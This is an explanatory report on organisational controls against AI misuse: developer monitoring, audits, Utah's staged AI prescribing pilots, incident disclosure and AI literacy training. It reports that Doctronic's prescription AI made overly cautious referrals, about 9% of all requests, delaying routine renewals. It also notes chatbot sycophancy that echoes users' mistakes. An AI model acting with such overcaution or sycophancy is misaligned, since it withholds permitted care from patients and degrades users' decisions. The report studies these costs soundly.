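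Checking more closely for misuse means reading private conversations, including ones about illnesses and legal trouble. A developer that read them all would be surveilling its users. Some business customers therefore insist on contracts that bar the developer from keeping records of their conversations, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. These arrangements protect confidential information but make misuse harder to investigate.

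The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Once it runs on someone else's computer, the developer cannot monitor its use through logs or close the user's account. The user can also retrain the model to refuse less. The developer's main chance to prevent misuse is before release, when it can test what the model would do if someone tried to misuse it and decide whether to publish it.

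Customers can't easily tell whether a developer's safeguards work as advertised. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check such claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to the models. Deliberate misuse is one of the four kinds of risk they want audits to cover. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, and new reviews to follow major releases and serious incidents. This is sensible because a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next. But the proposal depends on having enough skilled auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

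### When an organisation changes a use

Staff at an organisation that buys an AI system may start using it for something new without noticing. *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, an entry in a risk framework for the financial industry by FINOS, gives the example of a bank that introduces a language model to help with client messages and later uses it to generate investment advice. Both tasks involve writing to clients, so staff may not see the second as a new use.

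The best-known general guide to preventing such misuse is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work into four functions: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (describing the use and who could be affected), measure (testing and tracking the risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them).

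Suppose the hospital with the X-ray software wants to let junior doctors send patients home at night if their X-rays are low in the queue. Under "govern", it would keep a register of approved uses, each with a named owner who can refuse a change. The register has to list uses, not just products, because the new plan would fall under an entry for "X-ray software" but not under one for "sorting X-rays for a radiologist to read".

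The hospital also needs a review rule that staff can easily apply on a busy ward. Instead of the vague "review any significant change", the rule should require a review whenever the output goes to a new group of staff, informs a new decision or concerns a new kind of patient, or when the provider releases a new version. The plan meets the first two conditions. Under "map", the owner would then record that doctors will now treat a ranking as a diagnosis, which might be reason enough to reject the plan.

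If it isn't, the hospital can test the plan on its own records. Suppose it checks 2,000 past night-time X-rays, 120 of which showed pneumonia, and finds 18 of those 120 in the bottom half of the queue. A low place in the queue doesn't rule out pneumonia, so the owner should reject the plan.

The hospital might then propose a more limited use, such as waking the on-call radiologist when the software gives an X-ray a high ranking. For the first month, the radiologist would still read every night-time X-ray, and the owner would count the urgent ones that would not have triggered an alert. If the results were good, the hospital could rely on the alerts and check a sample of the other X-rays each morning. It would also need to keep the old on-call arrangements available, so that someone could read the X-rays if it turned the alerts off.

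The NIST framework doesn't set a pass mark for any of this, and a hospital could complete every step and still approve a bad idea. Kim and colleagues point out that the framework is mainly for self-assessment, which is partly why they propose outside assessors. Their matrix lists what each group, from managers to the people affected, is responsible for at each stage. That could help where no department takes responsibility, as happened with the police agencies in Robert Dillon's case.

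### How common the controls are

It is unclear how many organisations take all of these steps. In a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, only about two in five employees said that their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Almost half of those who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's AI rules, for instance by uploading company information to a public chatbot. These answers are now nearly two years old, and some employees may not have admitted breaking rules. Breaking a rule also does not necessarily mean relying on a system too much, since an unapproved chatbot can summarise a memo well.

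Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, named AI as a material risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. However, a company can make this disclosure without keeping a register of where it uses AI.

### Widening a use in Utah

Utah is running a public test of expanding an AI system's use in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began using AI there to assess acne and issue initial prescriptions for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

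Patients upload photos of their face and answer questions about their health. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

The contract also guards against function creep. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its 12-month exemption from the normal rules for any service outside its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. If a town had bought licence plate readers on similar terms, it would have had to approve immigration searches before anyone could run them. The Utah agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms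 of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

In the first stage of a Utah pilot that lets AI prescribe acne treatments, two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them each week afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% each month. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) puts the moves between stages at 100 and 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage will cover about 500 further patients.

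Completing a set number of cases is not supposed to be enough for the AI to leave the first stage. It must also agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. The state's office says this must hold "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a change of stage after the first 100.

### What the early results can prove

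A record of no missed hard stops may be very weak evidence of reliability, because only patients who should be stopped can test it. If five of the first 100 patients should be stopped, a system that misses one in five such patients on average would still have a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If many of those involved hard stops, they could be much better evidence than the first 100 patients, though real patients may describe their conditions less clearly.

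The 95% agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to recommend whether to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In its first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. According to a review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of cases.

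Both figures can be right. If 91% is the share of individual reviews that agreed, then both physicians agreed in only about 85% of cases (91 + 91 − 97). Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, Doctronic's system would pass if one physician's approval were enough, but fail if both had to approve. The state should decide which count applies before the results come in, because a company will prefer the more flattering one.

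Agreement with the AI is also weak evidence unless the reviewers judge independently. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its recommendations, although the state has started an independent review. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were. It would be better for them to decide before seeing it, at least in a sample of cases.

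Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish how often their AI disagrees with physicians, alongside how often physicians disagree with one another. This is a fairer standard than a fixed 95% agreement rate. If two dermatologists agree on only 90% of acne prescriptions, an AI can hardly be expected to agree with both more often than that.

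### What should stop the expansion

In Utah, a critical failure or severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and it triggers an immediate pause and a return to full physician review. A missed hard stop should probably have the same effect even if the patient is unharmed, because a similar miss might harm the next patient. The level of review should also stay the same if the AI disagrees with physicians clearly more than they disagree with one another, if the company's reports are incomplete, or if a new version of the model has replaced the one that produced the good results.

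Success with one group of patients shouldn't count as evidence for another. Nolla's adviser hopes to eventually lower the minimum age to 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and flu. Those uses should start again at the first stage. Utah has applied this principle to Doctronic, whose system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total but now needs 250 for each group of medications.

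Some critics oppose the staged approach itself. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by the US consumer group Public Citizen, objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, because physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This defence works well only for the first stage.

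Sampling can reveal a sudden decline but often misses rare mistakes. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check 100 of them, and one in 200 is dangerously wrong. The sample has about a 39% chance of including any of the month's five or so dangerous prescriptions. If the error rate rose to one in 20, the chance would be over 99%. A 10% sample is reasonable for mild acne, where the worst errors should be few and mostly reversible, but it would be much too small for heart medication.

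Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician saw it beforehand. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but it could also make the physician what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failures of a system that the company designed and the state approved.

### Learning from incidents

Organisations can also learn from past misuse, but only if someone records it. If the junior doctor's patient returns two days later with worse pneumonia, the hospital may put it down to an unlucky diagnosis. A useful incident report would include the software version, what the software displayed, what the doctor took it to mean and whether that use was on the register. Near misses are worth reporting too, because they reveal the same confusion before anyone is hurt.

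Companies rarely report such incidents to the public themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to US securities filings, the companies involved reported fewer than 2%. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies that had already disclosed the risk usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

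Disclosure also depended on the company's role. Companies that provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. This is worrying because deployers decide whether to change a system's use. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can omit risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without telling the deployer.

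The gap doesn't prove that deployers manage these risks worse. Securities filings are written for investors, so a large retailer might reasonably leave out a problem with one minor tool. A few companies also have a large effect on the figures. Tesla, which provides driver assistance to private motorists, had disclosed the risk type in 93% of its incidents. Disclosing a risk doesn't necessarily mean that a company has controlled it, as Tesla's record with Autopilot shows.

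Publicity seems to matter more when it puts pressure on a company. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi firm, recalled the software in all 950 vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to securities filings. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so a hospital may never learn that staff at another hospital misread the same screen.

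### What the controls cost

Controls delay good uses as well as bad ones. In the Doctronic pilot, the AI referred 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious. These overly cautious referrals made up roughly 9% of all requests, and each required a patient to have an appointment for a routine renewal. This is a small burden in a new pilot, but it would add up across a whole state, especially one whose officials complain of long waits and too few health workers.

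Reviews can also create a queue. If staff propose ten new uses a month and a committee can review four, 72 proposals will be waiting after a year. Some staff will give up, and others will paste their work into a chatbot on their own phones. The organisation then has the misuse it was trying to prevent, without the privacy terms of an approved system or anyone to notice mistakes. Because this use isn't logged, a strict policy can make the organisation's records look better while its practice gets worse.

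Organisations may do better to review fewer uses more carefully. They could approve harmless uses, such as summarising public documents, with a short form and a same-day answer, and keep the full process for uses that affect someone's health, job, money or freedom. It also helps to offer an approved tool that is about as good as the one staff would use secretly. Some people will still get round the rules, but the organisation can ask them why. For example, a recruiter might upload 400 CVs to a forbidden chatbot because she has only two days to read them, and a stricter ban wouldn't solve her lack of time.

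## What training can and cannot do

A course on AI wouldn't give the recruiter more time to read her CVs either. Training mostly helps with misuse caused by a lack of knowledge or skill. Its value therefore depends on what it teaches, and a course on AI can teach at least four different things.

| What people learn | Misuse it could prevent | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | A lawyer assumes that a chatbot looks cases up | Which of the answers are wrong |
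| Where this system fails | A nurse relies on a sepsis score from the first hour of a visit | Failures that nobody has found, or that arrive with a new version |
| How to check an output | A doctor accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis | Lack of time, or of the knowledge the check requires |
| When to refuse a use | A doctor discharges patients by their place in the X-ray queue | A manager who won't accept the refusal |

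A general lecture on neural networks would have done little to help the junior doctor who sent the patient with pneumonia home. The doctor needed to know that a low place in the product's queue doesn't mean healthy lungs, and to feel able to wake a radiologist.

None of the four stops someone who intends harm. A fraudster who runs a fake dating profile already knows it is fake, and a lesson on where chatbots make mistakes might only help him remove the mistakes that give him away. Training also does little to stop people who mean no harm but knowingly break a rule, as the Reno officer who arrested a man on an uncorroborated face match may have done.

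### Physicians who had already taken a course

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources.

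The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group got suggestions without planted errors, while the other got suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them, according to the trial's registration (*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva). About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

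Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given sound suggestions named the right diagnosis as the most likely one in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) records that the researchers registered the reasoning score as their main measure before the trial began.

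The average probably understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the flawed ones. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from ChatGPT helping the first group rather than misleading the second.

These results show that physicians can take a fairly long course and still be vulnerable to wrong advice. They don't show whether the course reduced the harm, because everyone had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented nearly half of the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 participants were physicians with AI training.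 A better test would randomly assign physicians to take the course either before or after they diagnose the cases.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared people with and without relevant training. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where every cadet learns some basics of working with AI. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

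Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison covers only the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the features themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These are percentages of trials, each involving one aircraft, not of people, and they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they count only the trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and sex.

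The cadets seemed no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. They reportedly rejected it in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. But these figures are doubtful. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of its correct advice. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people who kept a first answer that was already right. If it does, the figures are weak evidence of whether cadets accept useful corrections.

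The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets were all at one selective American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. They were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

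The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and for a measure of AI knowledge and experience. But that measure did not predict who followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, one might expect people who knew more about AI to have done better too. General military training, or taking the exercise more seriously, could explain the result equally well.

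Cadets also responded more than the public to what they read about their adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Asking how well a system has been tested is a useful habit that people can probably learn.

### Telling people and letting them practise

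Randomised tests of short lessons give clearer but discouraging results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave each of 36 Estonian school-leavers one of two texts. The longer text explained how ChatGPT works, its risks and how to use it sensibly, while the shorter one only introduced it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

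| | Short introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious in general without making them much better at spotting errors. If the same rates held for a system that is right 90 times in 100, the lesson would help students catch less than one extra wrong answer per 100 answers and lead them to reject about 16 more right ones.

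That may be too pessimistic, because the students spent an average of only about four minutes on the longer text, and 36 people are too few to rule out a useful reduction in overreliance. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce it. In one, the text warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. A specific warning like this gives people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

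Training that includes practice looks more promising. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues held a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. It covered how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging a prompt, evaluating the answer and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later, they used a chatbot for six science problems unlike those in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

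The 76 pupils who had attended the training used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. They used good prompts about as often as the other pupils, which suggests they had become more selective rather than generally more suspicious, although the study was too small to confirm this.

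Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly assigning pupils, so the classes may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, the results can't show how much the practice contributed.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to run a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar training for clinicians, including simulations with deliberately wrong AI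 advice. This seems sensible, but the paper does not report a test of it.

People also need to find out afterwards which advice was wrong. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They evidently noticed that it had changed their minds but couldn't reliably tell whether the change was for the better. Without a debriefing, the 26 might have come away believing that the chatbot had helped them.

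### Changing the moment of decision

Training has to still affect people's decisions months later, when they are tired or in a hurry. The alternative is to change the process they go through as they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such changes cognitive forcing functions and cites earlier research suggesting that they improve doctors' diagnoses more than education does.

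In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for them. Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. The combined result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deciding first.

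People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that lets its staff choose the tool they like most may therefore end up with the one that makes them least careful. The designs that reduced overreliance most also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't.

Deciding first can also make people cling to their own answer, which may be why the kidney doctors rejected so many of GPT-5's useful corrections. It may be best to reserve the method for tasks where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

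People should also keep their first answer to themselves when they consult a chatbot. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes fed into a chatbot's advice, which made the advice and the users' final performance worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but didn't stop mistakes from spreading through the conversation. A doctor who types "I think this is a migraine, do you agree?" has decided first but may not get an independent opinion.

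The Lahore researchers tried a different change in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians, again all with AI training, to see ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions with or without a "nudge". The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a rating and a traffic-light colour for the particular suggestion. Three of the six cases contained planted errors.

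Three language models from different families supplied the confidence ratings. According to the registration reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had taken AI training, so this gain came from adding a design feature to training.

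The true effect could be small, since the interval reaches down to 1.4 points. The score also covers all six cases together, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the lights gave a second opinion on each case. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so the other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

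### What the EU requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. It covers every kind of AI system, including both the recruiter's office assistant and the hospital's X-ray software. The measures must take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people they will use it on.

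From February 2025, the original article required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy to the best of their ability. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with a duty to support AI literacy. Under the new text, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and its advisory board of national representatives must adopt recommendations.

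There is a good case for the change, because nobody has established what level of literacy is sufficient, and a hospital could hardly guarantee one when physicians with 20 hours of training still followed planted errors. But the weaker duty makes it easier to comply without achieving anything. An employer could argue that a five-minute text on how chatbots work supports literacy, even though a similar text led Estonian students to reject more correct answers. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to check whether a course changed what staff do.

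The duty also doesn't cover most people who ask chatbots for medical or legal help at home. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI systems, but employers have to support only those who work for them or on their behalf. The separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems is stricter, but it doesn't apply yet.

### A programme that the evidence would justify

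Before training its junior doctors, the hospital with the X-ray software should ask whether training is the right remedy. If doctors rely on the queue because there is no radiologist at night, a course will mostly make them feel guilty without giving them a radiologist to consult.

If a course still makes sense, it could spend ten minutes on how the software works and most of the remaining two hours on real X-rays from the hospital's records. For each one, the doctors would write down their own reading, then see the software's ranking, and then learn what the patient had. Some of the low-ranked X-rays would show pneumonia. Most of the rankings should be sound, so that doctors also practise relying on the software when it is right. If the software makes errors more often in the course than on the wards, the trainer should say so, or the doctors may come to trust it too little.

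In the last part, doctors would practise refusing to use the system. One could play a busy consultant who says on the phone to "just go by the queue", and another could say no and call the radiologist. This is useful only if the hospital has agreed beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for the delay. Of the four skills, refusal has the least evidence behind it, because all of these experiments tested how people handle a system's output, not whether they would decline to use the system.

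Doctors should repeat a short version of the course whenever an update changes how the software fails. The hospital could also build the lesson into the software, for example by having it ask for the doctor's own reading before it shows the ranking. No one seems to have tested this whole combination, so the hospital would need to run its own test.

### How to tell whether it worked

The hospital could randomly assign half of the doctors to take the course in March and half in June, and test everyone in May. It would then have an untrained group to compare with, and every doctor would still get the training. The test should use new X-rays with known diagnoses and include both good and bad rankings.

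Agreement with the software is a poor measure of whether doctors rely on it appropriately. If the software is right 95% of the time, a doctor who copies its answers without checking them will agree with it every time and appear to be doing well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats overreliance and underreliance as separate errors. The hospital should record both, along with how accurate the doctors' final decisions are and how long they take.

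The test also needs enough wrong outputs. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of wrong outputs that doctors accept, it would need about 170 decisions on wrong outputs in each group. In practice it would need more, because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. Puppart and Aru had about 70 per group. Five wrong rankings for each of 20 doctors would give only 100 decisions, so a single hospital might have to run the test with other hospitals.

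Asking doctors whether they found the course useful would be much easier, but their answers would be weak evidence that it worked. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely after reading the text, even though it made them reject more right answers. In Clerc's study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

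The hospital should also repeat the test after about six months, since the workshop results come from only two days after the training. It should decide in advance what result would count as failure. If trained doctors still accept a third of the dangerous rankings, a longer course probably won't make the night shift safe, and the money would be better spent on a radiologist.
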